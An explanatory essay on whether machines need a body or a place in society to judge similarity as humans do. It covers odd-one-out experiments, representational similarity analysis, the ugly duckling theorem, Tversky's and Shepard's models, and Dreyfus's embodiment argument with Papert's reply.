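# Do Machines Need a Body and a Society to Judge Similarity as Humans Do?

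## What does it mean to share a similarity judgement?

A similarity judgement is an assessment of how alike two or more things are. People make such judgements all day, mostly without noticing, and they largely agree with one another: they see a cat as more like a dog than a candlestick. They also use similarity to apply what they have learned to new cases. Scholars disagree about where this shared sense of similarity comes from. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a machine would share it only if it had a human-like body and human needs. The sociologist Harry Collins replied that what matters is membership of a community with a common language. Computers can now take the same similarity tests as people, so their answers have become evidence in this debate.

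Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out among photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat, but most computer vision models choose the cat. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, attribute this to the models giving more weight to surface features, such as background colour and texture, than to the kind of animal. On an easier set (a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake), both people and models choose the cake.

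The fox and the starfish are part of a wider pattern. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, identified the properties that best explained millions of such choices, some made by people and some by an image classifier. Two raters labelled most of the properties behind the human choices as semantic, meaning that they concerned what a thing is or what people know about it. They labelled a much larger share of the classifier's properties as visual or as a mixture of visual and semantic.

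The example doesn't show whether a machine would need a body, or a place in human society, to pick the starfish. A vision model has never stroked a cat or been corrected in everyday conversation, but it also learns from different material than a child does and for a different purpose. Any of these differences might explain its odd choice. Telling them apart requires a way to measure agreement and clearer definitions of "need", "body" and "society".

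### Ratings, sorting and the odd one out

The most direct way to measure similarity is to ask for a number. In one set of ratings used in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), people scored pairs of objects from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). But one person's 7 may be another's 5, and a person may have no clear sense of how similar two things are. Sorting avoids numbers. People put similar things together in piles or, in a finer-grained version called the multi-arrangement task, move pictures around a screen until the distances between them match how similar they seem.

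In the odd-one-out task, the judge sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that this task does not require people to interpret a scale the same way or to know how similar they find two things. The task is also easy to give to a machine.

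But the third item affects which similarity matters. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Things outside the triplet can have the same effect. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, reworked data in which people had chosen the pictures most like a central one. With a deer in the centre, people had chosen a dog and a horse-drawn cart but not a canoe. A model that did not take the deer into account left out the dog instead, presumably because a cart and a canoe are both vehicles.

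Researchers usually deal with this by averaging over many third items. They treat the similarity of two items as the average chance that a judge will keep them together. This shows how people group things with no particular purpose in mind, which is useful for comparison but leaves out part of what people can do.

The largest collection of this kind uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 objects. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) analyses about 1.46 million odd-one-out choices made online. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) raised the total to 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. Participants saw the pictures without labels or captions, but language still influenced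 the test because the objects were chosen to represent the concrete nouns of American English. A model that does well on THINGS has matched one population's choices among objects that one language has names for.

### Embeddings

There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so even 4.70 million answers cover less than half a per cent of them. Researchers estimate the missing answers with an embedding, which gives each object a list of numbers that they can use to calculate how similar any two objects are.

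Zheng and colleagues fitted theirs to the human choices alone. Each object starts with a random list of numbers. The similarity of two objects, S, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, so it is large when both score highly on the same dimensions. For objects i, j and k, the model gives the probability that a person will keep i and j together as

exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

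If the similarities were 3 for chair and stool, 1 for chair and lamp, and 0 for stool and lamp, the model would predict that people keep chair and stool together about 84 per cent of the time. A fitting procedure then adjusts all the lists so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. It keeps every number at zero or above and pushes most of them towards zero, so each object has a fairly short description.

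The first version needed 49 dimensions, and the larger dataset yielded 66. The dimensions were not specified in advance, yet people had little trouble naming most of them. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) gives "food-related" and "red" as examples. The model also predicted judgements it had not been fitted to. Zheng and colleagues chose 48 objects, refitted the embedding without any triplet that contained two of them, and collected human choices for every possible triplet within the 48. The predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.90.

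A neural network needs no such fitting, because it already turns each picture into a list of numbers while computing its output. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these lists by the angle between them (cosine similarity), found the closest pair in each triplet and counted the remaining picture as the network's odd one out. The researchers worked out this choice from the lists, so the network did not decide in the way a participant does.

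### Comparing two judges

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how well two judges agree after each has compared every pair in a set. It puts each judge's answers into a table of pairwise dissimilarities and then correlates the two tables. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method for neuroscience, where no one knows which unit in a computer model corresponds to which channel in a brain recording. RSA does not require knowing this correspondence, because the two tables have the same rows and columns even though a person and a machine may have nothing in common inside.

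A small example can be worked by hand. Four objects (a chair, a stool, a tree stump and a lamp) make six pairs. Two judges rank the pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6):

| Pair | Judge A | Judge B | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair–stool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stool–stump | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| chair–stump | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| chair–lamp | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| stool–lamp | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
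| stump–lamp | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16. Spearman's rank correlation for six pairs is therefore 1 − (6 × 16)/(6 × 35), or about 0.54, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Judge A groups the objects by whether one can sit on them, and Judge B by whether they count as furniture. In the odd-one-out task they would agree on two of the four triplets, the two that contain both the chair and the stool. They would disagree on chair, stump and lamp, for example, because A would drop the lamp and B the stump.

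Ranks are safer than raw values here because they don't assume a straight-line relation between one judge's dissimilarities and another's. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because there is often no reason to expect such a relation. They also suggest having at least six items for the simplest statistical test, and many more are better. The 0.54 comes from only four objects, so it illustrates the calculation but isn't evidence about any real judges.

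A correlation also measures how much two judges agree but does not show why they differ, a limit that Mahner and colleagues stress. The correlation of 0.54 does not show that sitting or furniture played any part. Even a perfect correlation of 1 would not show that two judges had reached their order in the same way, and whether matching answers amount to a shared judgement is a further question.

### The human ceiling

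No model should be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. The human ceiling is an estimate of that limit. For THINGS, Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. After they discarded unreliable responses, 614 triplets had at least 20 answers. Across these triplets, an average of 67.3 per cent of people gave the most popular answer. A model that gives one fixed answer per triplet can't score higher than this, because the best it can do is choose the most popular answer every time. The embedding from Zheng and colleagues reached 63.7 per cent.

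Random guessing scores 33 per cent, so a model that agrees with people on 60 per cent of triplets has come nearly four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

People agree only about two-thirds of the time partly because random triplets are often hard. It is harder to pick the odd one out of knife, table and candelabra than of cat, dog and candelabra. But people also differ from one another in consistent ways. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same triplet twice, the answers implied a ceiling of about 86 per cent agreement, compared with about 68 per cent between people. The 86 per cent is best read as an upper bound, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some participants may have remembered their first answer. Even so, a fair part of the disagreement looks like real variation between individuals rather than carelessness, which suggests that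 even humans share a sense of similarity only to a degree.

Under RSA the ceiling is a range. Nili and colleagues get the upper end by averaging everyone's tables and correlating each person's table with that average. This slightly inflates the correlation, because the average includes that person's own table. They get the lower end by correlating each person's table with the average of everyone else's. A model that falls within the range passes the test, but perhaps only because the test was weak. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that more data might still reveal the model's shortcomings.

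A model can score above some measures of human agreement. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained models on human-like choices and tested them on triplets of broadly different objects. The best model agreed with the majority answer 68.6 per cent of the time, while agreement among the participants was 61.9 per cent. The higher score does not make the model more humanlike than the participants, because a majority vote removes individual quirks, and a model that has learned the typical answer will match the vote more often than a typical person does.

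### Why similarity matters for learning

Agreement about odd ones out matters because generalisation depends on it. Generalisation is the extension of a response learned on some cases to new cases that the learner treats as being of the same type. Suppose a town bans chairs from its main square, and A and B have only their own sense of similarity to decide what else the ban covers. Both will keep stools out. If they extend the ban further, A will clear away the tree stump and B will clear away the lamp, because they have learned different things from the same rule. Most people would side with A if the ban was meant to stop loitering, and with B if the square was being emptied of household goods for a parade.

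The same thing happens in vision models. In a standard image classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. If such a system is given one lizard as its example of an animal, it is liable to extend the word to the plants. After the classifier was trained further on human-like similarity choices, the lizards lay closer to the other animals. Across several models and ten sets of images, this training improved learning from a single example per class in 32 of 40 comparisons. So human-like grouping usually helps with tasks that humans have set.

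### Whose body, what society, and necessary for what?

The question of whether a machine needs a body can mean two things. The first is whether it needs individual embodiment, which means having and using a body of its own while learning. A child learns by sitting on a stump that it will do for a chair. Psychologists call this an affordance, an action that a thing makes possible for a creature with a given body. The second is whether the machine needs a language shaped by its speakers' bodies. English speakers have a word for chairs and often talk about sitting because they have knees and backs and get tired. Someone who had never sat down could learn a good deal about stumps from that talk. Collins's social embodiment thesis is a claim of this second kind. It holds that the typical body of a species shapes the world and the language that its members share. A computer that learns from text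 has no body, but nearly everything it reads was written by people who have one. If it groups the stump with the chair, that counts against the need for individual embodiment but does not show that bodies are irrelevant.

Social context is just as ambiguous. Society can provide data, such as books, picture captions or several million odd-one-out choices, and it can also provide correction. A child who calls a lamp a chair gets a laugh or a "no", tries again, and in time becomes able to correct others. This is socialisation, becoming a competent member of a community by living in it and being corrected by its members. Training a model on stored human choices falls somewhere between the two. The procedure adjusts the model whenever its answer differs from the human one, but the people who made the choices are no longer involved and never learn how their choices affected the model.

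A body or a society might be necessary in three senses: for humans, given how children develop; in practice for machines, given the data and methods engineers have; or in principle, for any system. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. The vision models that rejected the cat show at most that their training was not enough, since different training might succeed without adding a body. If one machine without a body reached the human ceiling on a broad and fair test, that would refute the claim that nothing can match human similarity judgements without a body of its own, but it would not explain how children come to make them.

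## Why can similarity not simply be read off the world?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected the idea that similarity exists in things themselves and can be counted. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". If similarity did exist in things themselves, anyone who looked carefully should notice that a cat has more in common with a dog than with a candlestick, whatever body they have. A machine that grouped things strangely would have missed some facts, and better sensors or more data would correct it.

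### Counting shared properties

Sharing one property can't be enough to make two things similar, because any two things have some property in common, and everything would then be similar to everything else. Requiring them to share all their properties is too strict, because then no two things would be similar. The natural compromise is to count shared properties, so that a cat is more like a dog than like a candlestick because it shares more properties with the dog.

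Any two things have endless properties in common. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985) illustrated this in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* with plums and lawnmowers. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. Neither existed ten million years ago, neither hears well, and a person can drop either of them. They also differ in endless ways. Since a plum and a cherry have endless properties in common too, counting shared properties does not show that the plum is more like the cherry than like the lawnmower.

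Most of these properties are silly, but someone would have to decide which ones to throw out before counting the rest. Quine (1969) made the same point in *Natural Kinds*, writing that a definition of similarity by shared properties leaves us with the "unpromising task of settling what to count as a property". The logic of sets doesn't help, since any things at all can form a set.

### The ugly duckling theorem

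Counting only a finite number of properties does not solve the problem either. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which states that if every way of grouping a set of objects counts as a property, then any two of the objects share exactly as many properties as any other two.

With two ducklings and a swan, for example, there are eight ways to choose some, all or none of the birds. Each choice defines the property of being one of the chosen birds.

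| Birds with the property | Shared by the two ducklings? | Shared by duckling 1 and the swan? | Shared by duckling 2 and the swan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Duckling 1 | No | No | No |
| Duckling 2 | No | No | No |
| Swan | No | No | No |
| Both ducklings | Yes | No | No |
| Duckling 1 and swan | No | Yes | No |
| Duckling 2 and swan | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
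| Total shared | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For any two of n objects, a group that contains both can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such groups. This number is the same for every pair. If each group counts as a property, any two of the 1,854 objects in THINGS share 2^1852 properties, whether they are a chair and a stool or a chair and a lizard.

Counting differences as well still leaves every pair of objects equally similar. There are also 2^(n−2) groups that contain the first object without the second, and as many that contain the second without the first. If similarity is the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two objects has, it is one third for every pair. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls this conclusion "barely believable" and asks which assumption we should give up.

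### Can we ban the odd properties?

We can use ordinary words to describe even something that hardly looks like a real property, such as being either duckling 1 or the swan. If duckling 1 is the only bird with a spotted bill and the swan is the only one with a long neck, then "has a spotted bill or a long neck" is true of those two and false of duckling 2. Watanabe's result covers every property we can build from a starting list with "and", "or" and "not".

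Banning properties built with "or" would rule out many good properties, as Blumson explains. To be red is to be scarlet, crimson, maroon or some other shade of red, so a strict ban would rule out red.

The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a more careful rule, which rejects properties built with "or" or "not" but allows those built with "and" if some object has both parts. Suppose an apple is red and round. Then red-and-round is a property too. But being red is the same as being red or red-and-round, because the second option adds no new cases. So red is an "or" property, which the rule forbids, unless red and red-and-round are the same property. The same reasoning applies to round, so red and round must also be the same property. Blumson concludes that under Armstrong's rule each object has only one property, so no two different objects resemble each other at all, and every pair ties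 at zero instead of one third.

The same problem arises when we generalise. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the ugly duckling and Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds as examples of one kind of relativity. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. Someone who expects emeralds first examined after the date to be green like the earlier ones will predict green emeralds, while someone who expects them to be grue like the earlier ones will predict blue ones. Both have seen the same emeralds, so more observations before the date would not settle their disagreement.

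### Giving some properties more weight

The tie disappears if some properties count for more than others. If "is a duckling" has a weight of 5 and every other property in the table has a weight of 1, the ducklings score 6 for what they share (5 + 1), while each duckling scores only 2 with the swan. If "has a spotted bill or a long neck" gets the weight of 5 instead, the arithmetic works equally well, but duckling 1 now goes with the swan.

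Blumson favours solving the problem with weights, and points out that banning a property amounts to giving it a weight of zero. He also looks for rules that any sensible weights should follow. For instance, "red and round" should count at least as much as "red", and "red or green" should count no more than "red". He first considers a rule from probability theory, under which "red or orange" must weigh the same as "yellow or purple" if red weighs the same as yellow and orange the same as purple. Yet red and orange things look more alike than yellow and purple things do, so he loosens the rule to let the two weights differ. The looser rule allows the right weights, but the fact that red is close to orange has to come from something other than logic.

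Goodman also considered weighting properties by importance, but thought the weights too changeable to rely on. At an airport check-in, a bystander may group bags by colour and size, the pilot cares more about weight, and the passengers care where the bags are going and who owns them. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person has more reason to group the first with the third.

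He added that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" is redundant. For example, saying that two bags are similar in having the same destination means only that they have the same destination.

This is a good reason not to use similarity as a basic explanation, but a weaker reason to give up measuring it. Researchers can state the context in which people made their judgements, much as physicists state what a motion is relative to. Goodman himself accepted that if many laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of sensory qualities, those maps can serve as a standard measure under laboratory conditions. He denied that ordinary judgements could then show whether the measure was correct. So if a model matches people's choices in the odd-one-out tests, we can conclude that it agrees with people under the conditions of the test, but not that it has discovered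 how alike the things really are.

People do agree a good deal, however, so they must give similar weights to similar properties. The question is where those weights come from.

### Weights from evolution

Quine argued that we are born with some standards of similarity. A child who learns "yellow" from a few examples has to treat some new things as more like those examples than others. If everything seemed equally similar, the child would learn nothing from the examples. Later experience can change a child's sense of similarity, but it can't create the first one, because learning from experience already requires it. Quine called this starting point an innate spacing of qualities.

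Quine used natural selection to explain why our innate sense of similarity suits the world as well as it does. Animals that group poisonous berries with safe ones tend to die before they have many young, so the animals that survive have mostly inherited more useful groupings. But a useful grouping need not match the deepest divisions in nature. Quine noted that colour stands out strongly to us but matters much less in a scientific account of the universe. Seeing colour probably helped our ancestors find food. Scientists later replaced some of our early groupings, for instance when they stopped classing whales as fish.

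Bodies helped shape the weights humans use, since selection acts on animals that must eat and avoid being eaten. But an engineer could in principle copy those weights without repeating that history, just as a factory can make a hand-shaped glove without growing a hand. Quine's argument does show that a machine can't start with no sense of similarity and learn one entirely from examples. Its design must already favour some groupings over others.

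### Weights from context and purpose

Inborn weights cannot be the whole explanation if they change from one moment to the next. The psychologist Amos Tversky built this flexibility into a formula. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represented each object as a set of features and calculated similarity by weighing what two objects share against what only one of them has. For objects a and b with feature sets A and B, his contrast model is

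s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

Here A ∩ B is the set of features that both objects have, A − B is the set that only a has, and B − A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The non-negative weights θ, α and β set how much the shared features, a's own features and b's own features count, respectively.

The model can explain why similarity sometimes depends on the order of comparison. People typically judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. Suppose the shared features have a prominence of 6, North Korea's own features 2, and China's own features 8, because people know more about China. Let θ be 1, α be 0.5 and β be 0.1, so that people pay more attention to the country they are asked about first. Then North Korea's similarity to China is 6 − 1 − 0.8 = 4.2, while China's similarity to North Korea is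 6 − 4 − 0.2 = 1.8. An ordinary distance can't produce this difference because it is the same in both directions. The embeddings used with odd-one-out choices have the same limitation, but it matters less because the task doesn't ask people to compare in a particular direction.

Tversky also argued that the available options change the weights. In one experiment, people chose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three. Sweden was the most popular choice when the others were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary was the most popular when the others were Sweden and Norway. He reasoned that people pay most attention to features that help them sort the options into groups. In his account, people grouped the countries by the political division between eastern and western Europe when the list included both Poland and Hungary, and by geography when it included both Sweden and Norway.

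The evidence for this effect is weaker than it first looked. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one replication, by Evers and Lakens in 2014, with a mixed outcome. They found an average effect of 4.75 per cent, in line with Tversky's results. But Sweden could lose votes when Norway is added to the list simply because some people choose Norway instead, even if nobody thinks Sweden less like Austria than before. Once Evers and Lakens removed this possibility, the effect was 0.41 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

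Other evidence suggests that comparing two things can change which features people see in them. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner (1993) showed people an ambiguous figure alongside one of two clearer ones. Many people said that both figures had three prongs when the clear one had three, and that both had four when it had four. They concluded that people often work out how two things are alike while comparing them. This is a problem for any model that begins with a fixed list of features for each object, including the simplest version of Tversky's.

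If context sets some of the weights, a machine needs some way to respond to context. A body with needs is one way, since thirst changes which glasses belong together. An instruction can also change the grouping. Someone who isn't thirsty can still answer correctly when asked which two glasses are safe to drink from, if they know what is in them.

### Weights from the structure of the world

The weights might still come from the world, though less directly than by counting. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and he listed the charges and masses of particles among the most natural. But as Blumson notes, ordinary objects don't usually resemble one another in these respects. For example, the charge on their electrons isn't what makes a chair and a stool similar.

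The psychologist Roger Shepard found a more useful link between similarity and the world. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), he examined a dozen sets of data from people and pigeons on how readily they generalised from one stimulus to another, such as from one colour to a slightly different one. He arranged the stimuli in a "psychological space", in which pairs that were more likely to get the same response lay closer together. The probability of generalising then fell in a regular way with the distance d:

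g(d) = e^(−kd),

where k sets how quickly it falls. If it halves over one unit of distance, it will be a quarter at two units and an eighth at three. The result was not built into the method. Shepard's procedure assumed only that generalisation becomes less likely as distance grows, and left the shape of the curve open.

He explained the curve as a reasonable response to uncertainty. Suppose a bird eats a berry and finds it good. It can expect that some range of similar berries will be good too, but it doesn't know how wide the range is or where in that range this berry falls. Shepard called such a range a consequential region. On a single scale, such as colour, if the region has width w, a new berry at distance d from the first has a chance of 1 − d/w of falling inside it, or no chance if d is greater than w. Suppose the bird treats widths of 1, 2 and 4 as equally likely. Averaging over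 the three gives the following chances that a new berry is good:

| Distance from the first berry | Chance if the width is 1 | Chance if it is 2 | Chance if it is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The averages fall by roughly half or a little more at each step, so they nearly follow an exponential curve, even though none of the three columns does. Shepard showed that many other assumptions about the widths lead to much the same result.

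Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*, extended this account to generalizing from several examples and to things that don't lie along a simple scale. Their learner considers possible groups, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. If the examples are drawn at random from the true group, each example gives more support to small groups that fit than to large ones that also fit.

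Suppose a farmyard contains three ducklings, three swans, three goats and three pigs. A visitor hears someone call one of the ducklings a "wug" and, beforehand, considers three meanings equally likely: duckling, bird or animal. These groups contain 3, 6 and 12 members, so the chances of picking that duckling at random are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/12. The probabilities of the three meanings are now in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. A swan is a wug if the word means bird or animal, which has a probability of 3/7, or 43 per cent. A goat is a wug only if it means animal, which has a probability of 1/7, or 14 per cent. If the visitor hears two more random examples and both are ducklings, the ratio becomes 64 : 8 : 1. The swan's probability falls to about 12 per cent and the goat's to just over 1 per cent, because it would be quite a coincidence to hear only about ducklings if the word meant bird or animal.

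This also gives Tversky's weights a clearer meaning. A feature is a group the object belongs to, and its weight reflects how likely the learner thinks that group is to be the one that matters. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed that, for a single example, their formula matches a version of Tversky's model that uses a ratio instead of a difference.

But the swan is more likely than the goat to be a wug only because of the groups that the visitor considered. The visitor could also have considered a fourth meaning, "duckling or goat", with the same prior probability as the others. It has six members, like "bird", so after one example the probabilities of the four meanings would be in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1. The swan and the goat would then each have a probability of 3/9. If the visitor gave equal prior probability to every possible group of the twelve animals, every animal except the duckling already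 named would be equally likely to be a wug, which is the ugly duckling theorem again. Rational inference explains how a learner should use its prior assumptions, but it cannot work without them.

The world can still help shape those assumptions. Feathers, beaks and eggs tend to occur together, so a learner that had met many animals would have reason to prefer the category "bird" to "duckling or goat". Such regularities might lead very different learners to similar groupings, and researchers can test this by comparing models with each other. But a learner must treat different feathers as the same sort of thing before it can notice that feathers occur with beaks.

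### Consequential for whom?

Judging similarity requires a bias, but a machine can have one without a body, even if humans get theirs from having bodies. The image classifier that placed lizards near plants had no body, but it had plenty of bias from its design, its pictures and the task it was trained on, though not a human-like bias. Goodman and Watanabe show that every judge must favour some properties over others, but they don't show that this preference has to come from a body.

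A more modest argument for embodiment is that only a creature with a human-like body will end up with human-like weights. Shepard's theory allows for this, because whether a region is consequential depends on the creature. Some slugs can eat death cap mushrooms that would kill a person, so for them the death cap belongs with the edible mushrooms it resembles, while for us it belongs with poisons that look nothing like it. A tree stump is a seat for an adult, more like a table for a toddler, and neither for a snake. Dreyfus relied on this kind of dependence when he argued that the body guides how people generalise.

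Yet people don't need to suffer a consequence to learn from it. Nearly everyone who classes death caps with poisons has relied on somebody else's warning. A community that already agrees on what counts as poisonous, the sort of agreement Wittgenstein thought language requires, can teach that grouping to a member who has never eaten a mushroom. Whether it could also teach it to a machine depends on how much of what matters to people gets into what they say, write and record. People can easily write down a warning about death caps, but would find it harder to say exactly how high a stump can be before it stops being a comfortable seat. Most have never needed to, because they can sit on the stump and find out.

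## Why did Dreyfus hold that a machine needs a human-like body?

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, while researchers there were trying to program computers to play chess, recognise objects and stack blocks. Most of this work was symbolic AI, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicitly defined features and facts. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart traced the idea to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", and to Leibniz, who hoped to break every concept into simple elements and give every object its own number. On this view, a machine would not need a body to learn everything about an object such as a chair.

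In 1967, Dreyfus published a paper in the *Review of Metaphysics* arguing that computers must have bodies to be intelligent, and he developed the argument in a book five years later. His early argument concerned how people recognise things at all. When neural networks began to replace hand-written rules, he turned to why people generalise in the same way as each other, and he gave the body a different role in his argument.

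### Recognition without a checklist

A symbolic program might recognise an apple by testing its shape, colour and surface and comparing the results with a stored list. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus objected that people can't work this way, because how a feature looks to them often depends on what they take the whole to be. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. A person can't use the dust to tell that the apple is wax if they see it as dust only after deciding that it is wax. Similarly, a beat is syncopated only in relation to the rest of the rhythm.

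Dreyfus found his best evidence in speech. Listeners hear the same sound wave as different speech sounds, depending on what they expect the speaker to mean. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger had described machines that measured several features of a sound, treated the measurements as coordinates in a space, and divided the space into blocks, one for each sound or word. This worked for up to somewhere between 20 and 100 distinct sounds, but with more, the blocks became too small and crowded to keep apart. Oettinger suggested, with some reluctance, that listeners grasp the meaning first and pick out the words and sounds afterwards, if they do so at all.

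To explain how people could have some idea of the whole before they make out the parts, Dreyfus drew on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. Husserl described two kinds of background to whatever a person is attending to. The outer horizon is the surrounding situation, which people mostly ignore but which affects what they notice. The inner horizon is what they expect of the thing beyond the part in view. For example, someone looking at the front of a house sees it as a house with a back rather than a flat wall.

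Dreyfus illustrates the outer and inner horizons with an example. Suppose you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake. According to Dreyfus, the first sip tastes of neither, and you want to spit it out. If you think of milk quickly enough, the mouthful starts to taste of milk, and you can then tell whether it is fresh or sour, whole or skimmed. You try "milk" and not "petrol" because you are having a meal, and this outer horizon has already limited what might be in the glass. Once you have the right idea, you know what else to expect from your past experience of milk, which is the inner horizon.

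Dreyfus rejected the reply that a computer could do this too, by listing the drinks likely at a meal and checking which one best fits the taste. The computer would be comparing its guesses with fixed data, he argued, whereas for the drinker the taste itself is unsettled until the right guess comes. This is a fair description of how the surprise feels, but it is weaker evidence about what the brain is doing, since a person might compare guesses without being aware of it.

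### From expectation to the body

Dreyfus followed the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who placed these expectations in the body's readiness to act, whereas Husserl had placed them in the mind. A dancer who has caught a rhythm is ready for the next beat without having to state a rule for when it will come. To feel silk, people have to move their hand in a certain way and expect a certain result, and until they learn to do this they feel only something confused. Looking is also a skill, because it involves focusing, finding a good angle and picking out details.

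Bodily skills also carry over from one sense or limb to another. A person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, with a foot or by looking. A program would need separate lists of features for how the surface looks and how it feels, and a way to match them.

Dreyfus thought that the same kind of readiness explains how people can see things as alike when they have no feature in common. A kitchen chair, a tree stump and a beanbag differ in shape, material and weight, but a tired person can prepare to sit on any of them. On this account, people group the three by what their bodies are ready to do, rather than by comparing them and noticing a shared property.

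### Why a robot on wheels would not help

The obvious remedy was to give the computer movable parts, and the MIT group was already building a mechanical arm and hand guided by a television camera. Dreyfus thought that such parts, even on wheels, would make no difference as long as a program of explicit rules controlled them. To pick up a block, the program had to work out where the block and the arm were, then calculate how to bring them together. People don't seem to do this. They can switch from scratching an ear to scratching their backs without calculating any geometry, even though the second position isn't just an extension of the first. He suggested that such skills begin with random movement. An infant waves an arm, happens to touch something, finds this satisfying and does it again.

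Dreyfus distinguished having a body from controlling movable parts. A blind man notices his cane's weight and smoothness when he examines it with his hand, but when he walks with it, he notices the kerb. The programmed arm was always like the cane being examined, because the computer had to calculate the arm's location as an object.

A robot would also have no needs, and Dreyfus relied on needs to explain how people know what is relevant. In an example he took from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a man choosing a horse to bet on reads that the jockey's mother died yesterday, and he changes his bet. A program could store the fact that grief affects performance, but nobody would think to file it under horse racing, because it bears on countless other things too. A program that checked every fact about the jockey would never finish, and one that ignored most of them would sometimes miss the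 one that mattered. The gambler notices the death because he wants to win and already sees the race as something that can go wrong.

The programmer could give the machine a list of goals, but Dreyfus did not think this would be the same as having needs. Watanabe, who proved the ugly duckling theorem, had written that people have values while machines have only objectives. Dreyfus agreed that these differ but thought Watanabe had not explained the difference. He argued that a need is vague until something satisfies it. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before he met her, though afterwards it seems to him that he always had. A program's objectives must be specific from the start, and the program checks them only at set points, whereas a person's concerns constantly affect what they notice.

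Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. His objection to the robot on wheels therefore rested on the claims that intelligence depends on bodily skill and that explicit rules can't produce bodily skill. If a computer could learn a skill without explicit rules, his case against the robot would be much weaker.

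### How AI researchers replied

The most detailed early reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT. In the memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine a program as proof that nobody could write it.

In the 1967 paper, Dreyfus had found it hard to imagine how a computer could use a vague idea of a whole to settle what its parts were. Papert answered with a pair of equations:

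x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Nobody can settle either unknown before the other, but together the equations give 100 and 1. Adolfo Guzman's program did something similar with pictures when it separated a line drawing of piled-up blocks into individual objects. Each point where lines met was ambiguous by itself, so the program combined the evidence from these points until it had interpreted the whole scene.

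This shows that a computer can handle parts and wholes that depend on each other, but it doesn't fully answer the wax apple example. In his book, Dreyfus replied to similar examples that the programmer had already given the parts a fixed set of possible meanings, and that the program merely chose between them. He believed that people do something more, but his evidence was mostly his description of what recognition feels like.

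Papert objected that how it feels to play chess doesn't show how a machine must play it, and shows little about how the brain does. He pointed out that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign that his retina was a mosaic of separate cells.

Papert also responded to the claim that people can recognise members of a family who have no "exactly similar" trait in common. If this meant exactly the same nose, he argued, then no program relied on such traits, because even two views of one person would not share them. If it meant roughly the same nose, a program could measure noses too. Thomas Evans had written a program that solved visual analogy puzzles by finding the changes that would turn one figure into another, and Papert asked why a program could not compare faces in the same way.

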